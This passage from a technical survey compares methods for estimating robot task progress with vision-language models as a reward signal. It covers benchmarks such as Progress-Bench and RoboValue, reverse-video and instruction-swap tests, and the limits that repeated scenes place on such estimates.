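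This resembles GVL's solved examples, but the demonstration stays in order and the prompt contains only one frame to score. *PROGRESSLM* introduced a benchmark for the task, Progress-Bench, with 3,325 images from 240 recordings. The recordings come from RoboMind, a collection of demonstrations in which people operated single-armed, two-armed and humanoid robots. To set the correct answers, Progress-Bench assigns a percentage to each key step and interpolates between them. If one step ends at 25% and the next at 50%, an image 40% of the way between them has a true progress of 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 35%. Interpolation still assumes steady progress, but only within each step rather than across the whole recording, as t/T does.

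Some questions show the demonstration from the same camera as the image, and others from a different one. Some questions have no valid answer because the object in the image does not match the one in the demonstration, and the correct reply is "n/a". These mismatches were made by changing the object named in the written steps, or by using image-editing software to recolour, replace or remove the object in the image.

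The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true progress for some of the models. The last column shows results from a two-stage prompt, explained below.

| Model | Demonstration in pictures | Demonstration in text | Pictures, two-stage prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
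| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Results vary widely between models. Even GPT-5 was better at ordering the images than at estimating how much progress each one showed, with a normalised error of 18.9% when the demonstration was in pictures. The benchmark's own model, ProgressLM-3B, had an error of 13.8% and a rank correlation of 0.90. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and was trained on other tasks of the same kind.

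The rank correlation of Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 0.84 to 0.51 when the image and demonstration came from different cameras instead of the same one, while that of GPT-5 stayed at 0.89. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was probably matching pictures by their overall appearance, since a model that recognised the state of the task should have a much smaller drop.

Written steps are harder to use than a demonstration in pictures because they list actions, and the model has to work out the state those actions leave behind. In one recording in the benchmark, a robot takes a pumpkin out of a pot. It handles the lid both at the start and near the end, and the written steps for the two moments are similar. To tell them apart, the model has to keep track of whether the pumpkin should be in the pot or on the plate at each point, which a demonstration in pictures shows directly.

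### Bunched answers and refusals

The answers also tended to bunch. Some models gave 0% or 100% to almost everything, some used a few values repeatedly, and some stayed near 50%. Few used the whole range smoothly. Qwen3-VL-2B's answers to the text questions were so uniform that its rank correlation was undefined. Bunched answers make a poor reward even when they are in the right order. If a model answers 50% for ten frames of careful folding and then 75%, the last movement gets all the credit.

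Most models also gave a percentage when the correct reply was "n/a", so a robot holding the wrong object could still earn a reward. Refusing more often does not solve this by itself. InternVL3.5-38B was fairly good at spotting impossible questions, but it also refused 37% of valid questions with picture demonstrations and 43% with text demonstrations.

The two-stage prompt tries to improve both the estimates and the refusals. It asks the model to:

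1. find the step of the demonstration closest to the current image, and explain the choice;
2. decide whether the image comes before, at or after that step, and adjust the percentage accordingly.

If no step matches, the model should output "n/a" throughout. For the dress, it might select the picture labelled 50% but output 45% because one sleeve is still loose.

The effect depends heavily on the model. In the table, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gains 0.30 and InternVL3.5-38B loses about as much. It also depends on the cameras, which the average doesn't show. For the 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the prompt raised the rank correlation by 0.11 to 0.18 when the cameras differed, but lowered it by 0.03 to 0.10 when they were the same. Searching for a matching step seems to help when the pictures look different, and to hurt when a direct visual match would have worked. The prompt also made most models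 better at recognising impossible questions, but led them to refuse more valid ones. With text demonstrations, the share of valid questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused rose from zero to 29%. A reward built on these answers needs a rule for handling refusals, such as keeping the last valid estimate.

### Keeping credit for finished steps

Newer general-purpose models can take frames from the whole attempt so far, in order, along with an explanation of how progress should behave. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol this way on 15 simulated and 20 real two-armed tasks. Each estimate uses a new request, with no memory of earlier ones, that contains the instruction and all the frames sampled up to that moment. The model is told to work out the stages of the task, keep counting work already done and lower the estimate if that work is undone.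 It answers with a whole-number percentage.

One of the tasks is to lift a pen holder, insert four pens and set the holder down. If the model divides this into six equal stages, lifting the holder and inserting three pens completes four of them, or 67%. The estimate should stay at 67% while the gripper goes back for the last pen, even though the arm is moving away from the holder. If a pen falls out, the estimate should drop to 50%. A prompt about only how close the scene looks to the goal gives no basis for treating the gripper's return differently from the loss of a pen.

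The prompt contains no previous estimate, so errors do not carry forward as they do in step-by-step prompting. But the model has to work out the stages again in every request. It might divide the pen task into six stages in one request and five in the next, which would make the estimate jump even though nothing had happened.

Liu and colleagues measured how steadily the estimates rise on expert demonstrations, where a straight line would score 1. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 0.19. Rounding to whole percentages explains some of the low score, because the measure also penalises flat stretches. In a one-minute recording with five estimates a second, whole-percentage estimates that never fall can change in at most a third of the intervals, so even a perfectly steady rise could not score much above 0.33.

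The order of the estimates was much better. Average VOC was 0.99 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.93 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.84 for Claude Opus 5.5. Liu and colleagues also ran TOPReward with its raw scores, after removing the written timestamps from the video input. It reached 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.82 with the 8B model. So on successful recordings, the token probability from a free model can order the frames about as well as a leading commercial model can.

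Liu and colleagues link GPT-6.1 Sol's strong results to the instructions about keeping and withdrawing credit. The instructions may well help, but they cannot fully explain the results, because the other two models had the same prompt. The gap is largest on long tasks in which the same scene recurs, where the rank correlation was 0.90 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.56 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Running each model with and without those instructions would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

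### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how many images each call contains, as well as in how many calls they make. For 30 estimates from 30 frames, GVL sends 30 images and step-by-step prompting sends 58. Comparing each frame with a demonstration of eight pictures requires 270. TOPReward and the RoboValue prompt send 465 if every call includes all the frames so far. TOPReward partly makes up for the extra images by skipping text generation, which is usually the slow part of a reply.

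For closed models, the choice also depends on what the provider's interface allows. TOPReward needs token probabilities and works best without a chat template, while the other methods need only an ordinary text reply. The suitability ratings below are judgements based on the results so far. "Live use" means scoring an attempt while it is still under way.

| Method | Calls for 30 estimates | Recorded data | Live use | Closed models | Open models |
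|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 1 | Good, and the cheapest | No | Good | Weak |
| TOPReward | 30, with no text written | Good for successful recordings | Possible with raw scores | Weak where a chat template is compulsory | Strong ordering, but check the prompt for each model |
| Updating the last estimate | 29, one after another | Slow, and errors carry forward | Only if the robot can wait | Usable | Poor |
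| One image and a demonstration | 30, independent | Good if a demonstration exists | Possible if the model is fast | Good with pictures | Varies widely by model |
| Ordered frames with credit for finished steps | 30, independent | Good, but expensive | Possible if the model is fast | Best ordering so far | Little evidence |

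## Testing whether an estimate reflects the task or only elapsed time

A counter that ignores the images and adds one point per frame gets a perfect VOC on a successful demonstration. Methods that show the model a longer clip in each request are most at risk of behaving like this counter. Chen and colleagues warn that VOC alone also cannot show that an estimate depends on the instruction.

Distinguishing an estimator that tracks the task from one that tracks only elapsed time requires a video or an instruction for which elapsed time gives the wrong answer. Playing a video backwards and changing the instruction are the easiest checks, because both need only successful recordings. Comparing successes with failures also requires labelled failures. The steadiness of the progress curve is worth measuring only for an estimator that has passed the other tests, since one that tracks only elapsed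 time produces a perfectly steady curve.

### Playing the video backwards

When a video of dress folding runs in reverse, progress falls while time keeps passing. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used this to test VLAC, a reward model they trained on about 4,000 hours of human and robot video. VLAC compares two frames and outputs the change between them, c, as a share of the work still to do. Adding up the changes gives a running estimate:

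v_i = v_(i−1) + c_i(1 − v_(i−1)), starting from v₀ = 0.

A model of this kind can get a VOC of 1 by always answering that the second frame is closer to the goal, because every positive c raises v. Its estimates then reflect only elapsed time. To detect this, Zhai and colleagues reverse the video and calculate a reversed-order correlation, which is 1 if the estimates fall all the way and −1 if they keep rising, as they would for a model that only counts time. One version of VLAC, trained without a large set of first-person human videos, showed part of this pattern on recordings of human hands, with a VOC of 0.58 and a reversed-order correlation of −0.41.

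The score that combines the two correlations, a and b, is 2ab/(a + b). This works when both are positive. For 0.58 and −0.41, it gives −2.8, which is outside the range of any correlation. For a perfect time counter, the score is undefined because a + b is zero.

Cycle-VOC, which Liu and colleagues introduced with their RoboValue benchmark, avoids the problem by taking a plain average. It plays the video forward and then backward as one continuous clip, so a model that sees the history still has the forward half in view. With ρ for the rank correlation between the estimates and the frames' original numbers,

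Cycle-VOC = ½(ρ_forward + ρ_backward).

In the backward half the original frame numbers fall, so correct estimates must fall too. Both halves include the turning point, and a half in which the estimate never changes counts as 0. Three invented estimators show how the score behaves on a five-frame video:

| Estimator | Forward half (%) | Backward half (%) | Correlations | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
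| Follows the pictures | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 100, 75, 50, 25, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Counts frames | 0, 12, 25, 38, 50 | 50, 62, 75, 88, 100 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Never lowers its estimate | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

Random numbers also average 0 on Cycle-VOC, so it is best read alongside VOC. For causal methods, the forward half is the VOC test, so the backward correlation is 2 × Cycle-VOC − VOC.

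Some reversed videos are physically implausible, such as one in which a bottle rises out of a bin into a gripper, and a model may misread them for that reason. The test also adds nothing for methods that score one image at a time, because they give a frame the same value in both directions. LIV, which compares a single image with the instruction, has the same VOC and Cycle-VOC, 0.083. For methods that send the whole history with each request, the test extends 30 frames to 59 and raises the total number of images across all requests from 465 to 1,770.

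### Changing the instruction

An estimator can pass the reverse test without using the task description. If it only measured how different the scene looks from the first frame, its estimates would usually rise as the robot worked and fall when the video played in reverse. The next check therefore keeps the video the same and changes the task description.

Liu and colleagues calculate how much the estimate rises over a successful video under an instruction ℓ′:

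G(ℓ′) = v_end(ℓ′) − v_start(ℓ′),

where the start and end values come from the first and last 2% of the video. The video counts as correct only if the true instruction gives a strictly larger rise than every wrong one. A time counter rises by the same amount whatever the text, so all its comparisons are ties and it scores 0.

The wrong instructions come from other tasks in the easier version, while in the harder version each changes one requirement of the true instruction. For a video in which a robot puts four pens into a holder and sets it down, the altered instructions tell the robot to use spoons instead of pens, leave the holder upside down, put the pens beside the holder, or put in exactly three pens. With four wrong instructions and one right one, guessing succeeds about a fifth of the time.

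A model can do well on the reverse test and badly on the instruction test. Robo-Dopamine is a trained model that compares pairs of states using a reference demonstration. The 4B version of its 2.0 preview scored 0.94 on both VOC and Cycle-VOC, but only 0.03 against instructions from other tasks and 0.01 against single changes to the instruction. In more than half of the single-change comparisons, the rise was the same for both instructions. Liu and colleagues think that the model gets the goal from the demonstration and makes little use of the text. Such a model could still reward a robot for repeating the demonstrated task, but not for following a new instruction.

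### Comparing successes with failures

A finished attempt should end with a higher estimate than a failed one. Liu and colleagues average the estimates over the last 2% of each recording and compare every success with every failure of the same task:

success score = (pairs in which the success ends higher) / (all pairs).

A counter that runs from 0 to 1 over each recording ends near 1 in all of them, so it cannot separate successful attempts from failed ones. In practice it scores 0.51, probably because the final samples fall at slightly different points. A counter that measured seconds could do much worse than chance, because failing robots often keep trying until the time limit, which would give failed attempts higher final values.

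How hard the test is depends on the failures it includes. In RoboValue, people operating the robots made mistakes on purpose, then usually carried on with the rest of the task. In one pen-holder scenario, a pen slips out of the gripper and the robot performs the insertion movement with the gripper empty. It then inserts the remaining pens and puts the holder down as usual. The final scene is one pen short of a success, but the movements look almost the same as in a successful run.

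Another option is to score an attempt by how well its estimates follow the frame order. Zhai and colleagues report that, with one reference example, VLAC's combined forward and reverse score was 0.89 on successful videos from the RoboFAC dataset and 0.44 on failed ones. The difference is useful, but a failed attempt would still score well if the robot worked steadily and dropped the object at the end.

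### Checking for jitter and flat stretches

A reward based on changes in the estimate needs a curve that moves regularly in one direction during a good demonstration. Liu and colleagues multiply two quantities to measure this:

stability = |v_N − v₁| / Σ|v_(i+1) − v_i| × (share of time in which the estimate changes).

The fraction compares the overall change with the total distance the estimate moves up and down. The second factor lowers the score for long flat stretches. To reduce the effect of noise at the ends, the overall change is computed from the average of the first three estimates and the average of the last three.

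Small errors have a large effect on this score. Suppose an estimator makes five estimates per second during a one-minute video, and they follow a steady rise from 0 to 100 but are alternately one point too high and one point too low. The steps are then about +2.3 and −1.7. Over 300 steps, the estimate moves a total of 600 points to gain 100, so its stability is only 0.17. The order of the estimates would still be almost perfect, but if they were used as a reward, every second step of a good demonstration would count as a small loss. An estimator that rises in ten jumps of ten points has no jitter, but its stability is 0.03 because its estimate changes in only 10 of the 300 intervals.

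The stability score also depends on the sampling rate. When Liu and colleagues sampled more densely, the score fell for all four models they checked, because denser sampling captured more of the small fluctuations. A stability score of 0.2 therefore means little without the number of estimates per second.

### Results on RoboValue

RoboValue's test set has 2,792 trajectories from its 35 simulated and real tasks, separate from the 3,500 demonstrations available for training. It includes expert demonstrations and recordings for testing repeated states, mistakes and alternative orders of work. The table gives results on the standard robots and scenes, without a demonstration or any training on the tasks. Simulated and real tasks count equally. The last three rows are reference estimators that do not use the video.

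| Estimator | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Right instruction beats those of other tasks | Right instruction beats four altered versions | Success above failure | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.904 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.933 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.502 | 0.886 | 0.139 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.528 | 0.881 | 0.058 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.936 | 0.253 | 0.559 | 0.256 | 0.598 | 0.142 |
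| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.815 | 0.388 | 0.572 | 0.313 | 0.670 | 0.086 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 | −0.004 | 0.099 | 0.215 | 0.523 | 0.005 |
| Constant value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time counter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.513 | 1 |

TOPReward with the 32B model scores slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon on VOC, but much worse on the backward half of Cycle-VOC. In that half, Gemini's estimates have a correlation of 0.84 with the original frame order, compared with 0.94 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.78 for Claude. TOPReward's correlation is −0.04 with the 8B model and −0.43 with the 32B model, so the 32B model's score mostly kept rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. Some of the larger model's advantage in VOC may therefore come from a stronger response to elapsed time.

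The commercial models' prompt, unlike TOPReward's, tells them to lower the estimate when the robot undoes its work, which probably helps them in reverse.

Even the commercial models are unreliable when a detail of the instruction changes. Each ranked the true instruction above all four altered versions in only about half of the videos. Changing the object causes the most errors. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the true instruction a larger rise than the wrong-object version in 61% of videos, compared with 94% when the action changed. Ties made up 11% of its object comparisons, perhaps partly because it answers in whole percentages. It also did worse than Gemini and Claude on both instruction tests, despite having the best VOC. A robot that picked up the wrong object could therefore receive much the same reward as one that picked up the right object.

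TOPReward's success score is much higher in its original paper than in RoboValue. Chen and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.965 with the 32B model, for 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. This is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure. RoboValue's success score of 0.598 has a similar meaning, although RoboValue compares attempts only within a task. Chen and colleagues also report 0.728 for GVL with the 8B model, using each attempt's VOC as its score.

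Part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. RoboValue uses only the log-probability of "True" near the end of the video. Chen and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "False" and measure how much the difference grows between the first and last three clips. They then add the result of a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. The failures also differ, and RoboValue's are probably harder to spot because most of the task is still done. The raw TOPReward score may not detect success as well as the combined score does.

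Changing the scene had little effect on the best results. With different surfaces and lighting and extra objects on the table, GPT-6.1 Sol kept a VOC of 0.97 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.92, but TOPReward's VOC with the 8B model fell from 0.82 to 0.64. Using a different robot unexpectedly raised TOPReward's Cycle-VOC with the 32B model to 0.54, and the backward correlation was slightly positive, at 0.15. How closely the score tracks elapsed time therefore depends on the videos as well as the method.

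Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the evaluators they tested. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select recordings, but the credit given to each step tracked how far into the attempt it came more closely than the state of the task.

### Why TOPReward can follow the instruction but fail in reverse

Chen and colleagues give good evidence that TOPReward's score reflects more than elapsed time. They scored finished videos of 20 tasks, each under all 20 instructions. They then converted the scores to positive weights and rescaled the 20 × 20 grid until every row and column added up to 1. A score that ignored the instruction would put 0.05 of each video's weight on the correct instruction. TOPReward put 0.420 there with the 8B model and 0.376 with the 32B model.

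The raw scores also depend on the instruction. They averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, so "True" was typically about 29 times as likely with the right one. A time counter would give the same average in both cases.

The good result on the grid is consistent with the poor Cycle-VOC, because the grid compares different instructions at the end of the video, while Cycle-VOC compares different moments under one instruction. A score that depended on both the instruction and the length of the clip would do well on the grid but badly when the video is reversed.

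A more specific possible explanation is the wording of the prompt, which asks whether the video shows a robot completing the task. If a clip shows a dress being folded and then unfolded, the answer is still yes at the end, because the robot did fold it. A model that answered this question correctly might therefore keep its score high throughout the backward half, which would produce a flat curve and a backward correlation near 0. The 8B model shows roughly this pattern. The wording would not explain the −0.43 of the 32B model, whose score kept rising. The most likely cause of that rise is clip length, even though Liu and colleagues had removed the written timestamps from the input. A simple way to test the effect of the wording would be to ask instead whether the task is complete in the last frame.

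The grid is also a weak basis for ranking methods. On the grid, Robometer, a trained reward model, put only 0.149 of the weight on the right instruction. But in RoboValue's test with instructions from other tasks, it scored 0.820, against 0.572 for TOPReward with the 8B model. The grid measures how far apart the scores are, while RoboValue counts only which instruction scores highest. Log-probabilities can spread over a much wider range than progress values between 0 and 1, which may favor TOPReward on the grid. The rescaling also corrects for instructions that score high with every video, but a robot learning from the raw score would not have that correction.

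### Much lower correlations on long tasks

In some tests, prompted estimators do badly even on forward order. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, compared GVL and TOPReward with two trained value models on three long tasks for two-armed robots. ViVa is their own model, which they built from a video generator. The other follows the design that Amin and colleagues used for π∗0.6. The table gives rank correlations on 50 recordings per task:

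| Method | Folding a shirt | Packing a box | Tidying a paper roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.263 | −0.114 | −0.096 |
| TOPReward | 0.090 | 0.499 | 0.241 |
| Value model in the style of π∗0.6 | 0.720 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| ViVa | 0.982 | 0.850 | 0.948 |

The trained models had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations of the same tasks, with labels computed from elapsed time, while GVL and TOPReward had no training on them. The tasks are also harder than most in the earlier tests, with time limits of four to five minutes and materials that bend and crease.

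Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompted methods scoring only a few moments of each video and not being trained on every frame. Sparse sampling cannot explain much of the gap, because thirty correctly ordered estimates, each held until the next, would still have a rank correlation with time above 0.99. The choice of model and prompt could matter far more, given how much a chat template alone can lower TOPReward's VOC. The results are a good reason to test an estimator on recordings of the intended task before relying on its average over public datasets.

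The same study includes a check that works on ordinary recordings with mistakes in them. Annotators mark the moments when the robot completes a stage or makes an error, and the check compares the average estimate just before and just after each one. The estimate should rise at completed stages and fall at errors. An estimate that only tracked elapsed time would rise at both. On shirt folding, estimates from the value model in the style of π∗0.6 rose at only 41% of completed stages, despite an overall correlation of 0.72, while ViVa's rose at 99%. ViVa's estimates also fell at all of the marked errors, compared with half for the other model. There were probably very few marked errors, since every model version Lv and colleagues tried on shirts scored exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 on them.

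## Ambiguous frames and repeated states

If a robot has to salt a pot of water and then add pasta, the frames just before and just after the salt goes in look the same, even though the task is further along in the second. In such cases, even a perfect model would need more than the frame itself to estimate progress.

### What a frame can leave out

Poor camera views sometimes lower GVL's scores. Its average VOC was only −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings from households. Ma and colleagues found that in many of the low-scoring recordings, the camera missed the robot's movements or something blocked the view of the arm or the object. On their own two-armed robot, the camera above the table had a clear view but captured too little detail for some tasks. Even with a solved example in the prompt, average VOC was 0.09 for opening a drawer and 0.19 for removing gears from a board,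 compared with 0.73 for passing a banana between hands. A better camera position could fix both problems.

A single frame cannot show how many times a robot has pressed a button that springs back each time, so estimating progress requires knowing what happened earlier. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) describes several versions of this problem with one instruction: move each red block to the green mat and back to its original place, one at a time, from left to right. A frame of the robot carrying a block back does not show where the block came from, and a frame of the middle block moving does not show whether the left one has already made its round trip. The frames just before and just after the robot sets a block down are also nearly identical.

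Some clips make equal sense played forwards or backwards, so GVL fixes the first frame. This does not help if the task ends in the state it began in. In one RoboValue task, a robot opens the bottom, middle and top drawers of a cabinet, then closes them in the opposite order. The number of open drawers goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, which is the same in reverse. An estimator that judged progress by this count would have a rank correlation of 0 with time.

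Cyclic tasks have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues name wiping and stirring as tasks that VOC may not suit, because it relies on an expert demonstration having only one correct order of frames. What counts as progress in stirring also depends on the instruction. Elapsed time is the right measure if the instruction is to stir for thirty seconds, but if it is to stir until the sugar dissolves, the video may not show how much has dissolved.

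### Three scoops into a mug

Suppose a robot has to put three identical scoops of cocoa into an opaque mug. The recording has six frames, which alternate between picture A, with the scoop in the jar, and picture B, with the scoop tipped over the mug. An estimator that judges each frame by its look must give every A the same value and every B the same value. In the best case, it gives B the higher one:

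| Frame | Picture | True progress (%) | Rank in time | Rank of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 33 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 67 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | A | 83 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 100 | 6 | 5 |

Tied frames share their average rank, so each A gets 2 and each B gets 5. VOC is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Both columns have a mean of 3.5. Multiplying the deviations from that mean, frame by frame, and adding them up gives

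3.75 − 2.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 − 2.25 + 3.75 = 4.5.

The squared deviations add up to 17.5 for time and 13.5 for the estimates, so

VOC = 4.5 / √(17.5 × 13.5) ≈ 0.29.

No estimator of this kind can score higher, even with a perfect model of the task. For n scoops the limit is √(3/(4n² − 1)), which falls to 0.17 for five scoops and 0.09 for ten.

Even the estimates with the lowest average error, 50% for every A and 67% for every B, are off by 22 points on average. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit of this kind on the error of any estimator that sees only the instruction and the current frame. If the changes in these estimates served as a reward, the robot would gain 17 points each time it tipped the scoop and lose 17 each time it went back to the jar. The second and third scoops would therefore add no net reward.

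Real frames are never quite identical. For example, the level of cocoa in the jar falls, and a model sensitive to small changes might detect this. But a robot pressing a button leaves no such clue.

### Why shuffling loses the count

Suppose a robot tips three scoops into a mug, and the six frames of the video alternate between two images, A and B, where B shows a scoop being tipped. With the frames in order, a model can tell that two scoops are already in the mug at frame 5, because that frame comes after two Bs. Generative Value Learning (GVL) removes this information when it shuffles the frames. If the prompt shows frame 1 and then frames 4, 5, 2, 6 and 3, the model sees A followed by B, A, B, B, A. It can work out that the robot tipped three scoops in total, but not which B came first. Swapping frames 2 and 6 would leave the prompt unchanged, so the model can only guess their order.

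An estimator that gives identical frames the same value has a correlation with time of exactly 0 over the five shuffled frames, or 0.46 if the fixed first frame is included. Breaking the ties at random would not improve the correlation on average.

Repeated states present a conflict that is hard to avoid. A model needs the frames in order to count scoops, but that order also lets it count frames, the shortcut that shuffling is meant to prevent. Sampling causes another difficulty, because a button press can fall entirely between two of GVL's 30 frames, and the model will then miss it even if the frames are in order.

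Showing a model only the last few frames in order does not solve the problem either. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which trains a reward model to predict the time between frames, gives an example in which the same picture appears both four steps and one step from the goal. A single-frame model must give both appearances the same value. The paper suggests using a loop counter or a window of recent frames. A window works if it includes something that distinguishes the two moments. But in the cocoa example, the last three frames are B, A, B after both the second and third scoops, so the window has to reach back to the start to count the scoops.

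### Scores on tasks with repeated scenes

RoboValue tests this with a score called Memory-VOC, which applies the ordinary VOC calculation to successful recordings of eight tasks in which similar scenes recur. Six tasks use a real robot, which presses a button five times, enters a number sequence on a keypad, strikes a drum, shakes seasoning over skewers, pumps dish soap onto a cloth, or opens and closes drawers. The other two are simulated, and in them the robot swaps two blocks or presses buttons as many times as number cards indicate. The simulated and real groups carry equal weight, so the two simulated tasks make up half of the score.

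The table compares Memory-VOC with two scores on ordinary demonstrations. Flora, Robometer and RynnValue are models trained on robot data, and the rest are general-purpose VLMs.

| Estimator | Memory-VOC | VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.907 | 0.936 | 0.253 |
| Flora | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.834 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.556 | 0.844 | 0.814 |
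| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.522 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.391 | 0.815 | 0.388 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.024 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| RynnValue-4B | −0.239 | 0.732 | 0.817 |

Robometer and RynnValue do well on ordinary tasks, including when the video runs backwards, but fail when scenes repeat. Both receive frames from earlier in the attempt, so having the history is not enough to prevent this failure. Robometer's score of 0.02 is what one would expect from an estimator that judges by appearance. All six real tasks end in a scene much like the opening one, with the drumstick back on the table or the drawers closed. An estimator that judges by appearance may therefore lower its estimate near the end, which could explain RynnValue's negative score.

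TOPReward with the 32B model has the highest Memory-VOC, but this does not show that the model has memory. A time counter would get a perfect 1, and on ordinary tasks TOPReward's score also tends to rise when the video runs backwards. The 8B version's Memory-VOC varies more than it should if the model could really count presses. It rises from 0.39 to 0.81 when a different robot performs the same tasks, and falls to 0.18 when the surroundings change.

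The evidence for using the history is stronger for GPT-6.1 Sol, since its estimates also follow reversed videos closely. But Liu and colleagues ran the two tests on different recordings, so the model could be responding to visible changes in ordinary tasks and to elapsed time when the frames show no visible progress. Reversing the repeated tasks would not separate these explanations, because a button press played backwards looks like another button press. A better test would be a video in which the robot presses the button twice and then waits for as long as the remaining three presses would take. The estimate should stay at 40%, whereas one based on elapsed time would continue to 100%.

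### Telling the model which step it is watching

*ProgressCompass* measures how much the missing information matters. Its benchmark has 120 recordings of 24 simulated tasks that require memory, divided by hand into 552 steps. Zhang and colleagues ran five progress estimators on the recordings twice, once with the instruction for the whole task and once with an instruction for the current step that included the missing fact, such as where a block came from.

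Given only the overall instruction, the five estimators were off by 16 to 31 points on average. One gave nearly the same value to all eight presses of a button. Another put progress at 78% when the robot had inserted only one of three tubes. TOPReward, the only estimator not trained on progress, had the largest error, 31.0 points. That is worse than always answering 50%, which would be off by 25 points on average if progress rose evenly from 0 to 100.

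With the right step supplied, errors fell by 77–82%, and TOPReward's fell to 6.7 points. Much of this improvement comes from the set-up, because people had marked where every step began and ended, and each estimate started from the step's true position. The recordings have 4.6 steps on average, so if the steps were equal, guessing the midpoint of the current step without looking at the video would be off by only about 5 points. When each step started from the estimator's own last value instead, the error was 9.4 points for TOPReward, but 17.1 for VLAC and 16.7 for ProgressLM, only slightly below its original 18.0.

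The hard part is therefore identifying the current step. Zhang and colleagues use a general-purpose VLM to identify it from the frames, a trained progress model to score that step, and another general-purpose VLM to check whether the step is finished. A text-only model coordinates the process. With Robometer as the progress model, this method cut the average error from 25.4 points to about 9, without human annotations during use.

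### Carrying a list from clip to clip

A single model can also keep track of the steps in writing. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, split a video into clips of two or four seconds and take four frames from each. For every clip, their model, R²VLM, does the following:

1. It reads the task, the four new frames and the list it wrote after the previous clip.
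2. It marks any newly completed steps, and merges, splits or reorders the remaining ones if the video does not match the plan.
3. It gives a percentage based on the share of steps completed.

With c for the written list, v for the clip, τ for the task and p for the estimate,

(c_t, p_t) = R²VLM(τ, v_t, c_(t−1)).

In the cocoa example, the list after the fourth frame would have two scoops marked as done and one still to do, so the estimate would be 67%. When the scoop returns to the jar, the picture looks the same as at the start, but the list still records the completed scoops. The method also requires fewer images for long videos. Thirty estimates use 120 images, compared with 1,860 if every request contained all the frames so far.

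The weakness is that the model may not recover from missing a step. When a model carries only a percentage forward, it can sometimes correct an error by looking at the picture. But after identical scoops, the picture doesn't show how many there were, so if the model overlooks one, every later estimate may be a scoop short.

R²VLM is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, first on written examples and then with reinforcement learning. They trained and tested it separately on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, and Ego4D, which contains real first-person videos of people. The table shows the average error and how often the estimate fell within the correct step:

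| Model | ALFRED, error (points) | ALFRED, correct step | Ego4D, error (points) | Ego4D, correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²VLM | 2.2 | 92% | 19.3 | 32% |
| GVL, fine-tuned on the same data | 6.2 | 83% | 26.8 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3 | 48% | 28.2 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 51% | 25.0 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 27.9 | 30% | 28.3 | 21% |

On ALFRED, most of the gain comes from fine-tuning, since it also greatly improved GVL with the same base model. The written list and the other differences between the two methods account for at most the remaining 4 points. On Ego4D, R²VLM does best but still puts the video in the wrong step about two thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes and to people doing the same task in different ways. GPT-5's error on Ego4D is about what always answering 50% would produce.

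A more direct test of the list compared R²VLM with a version trained in the same way but given the whole video each time. On Ego4D, this version became less accurate than R²VLM as the videos got longer, and its response time grew almost in proportion to their length, while R²VLM's stayed constant.

The skill transfers only partly to new kinds of video. After supervised training on Ego4D alone, the model's error on ALFRED was 19.6 points, better than the untrained model's 27.9 but far above the 2.8 it reached with ALFRED training. The tests cover long tasks in general, so they do not show how well the model keeps count of identical actions with the list. They also do not show how much a list would help a commercial model, because GPT-5 and Gemini received frames from the whole video instead of a running list.

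### Keeping more than one possibility open

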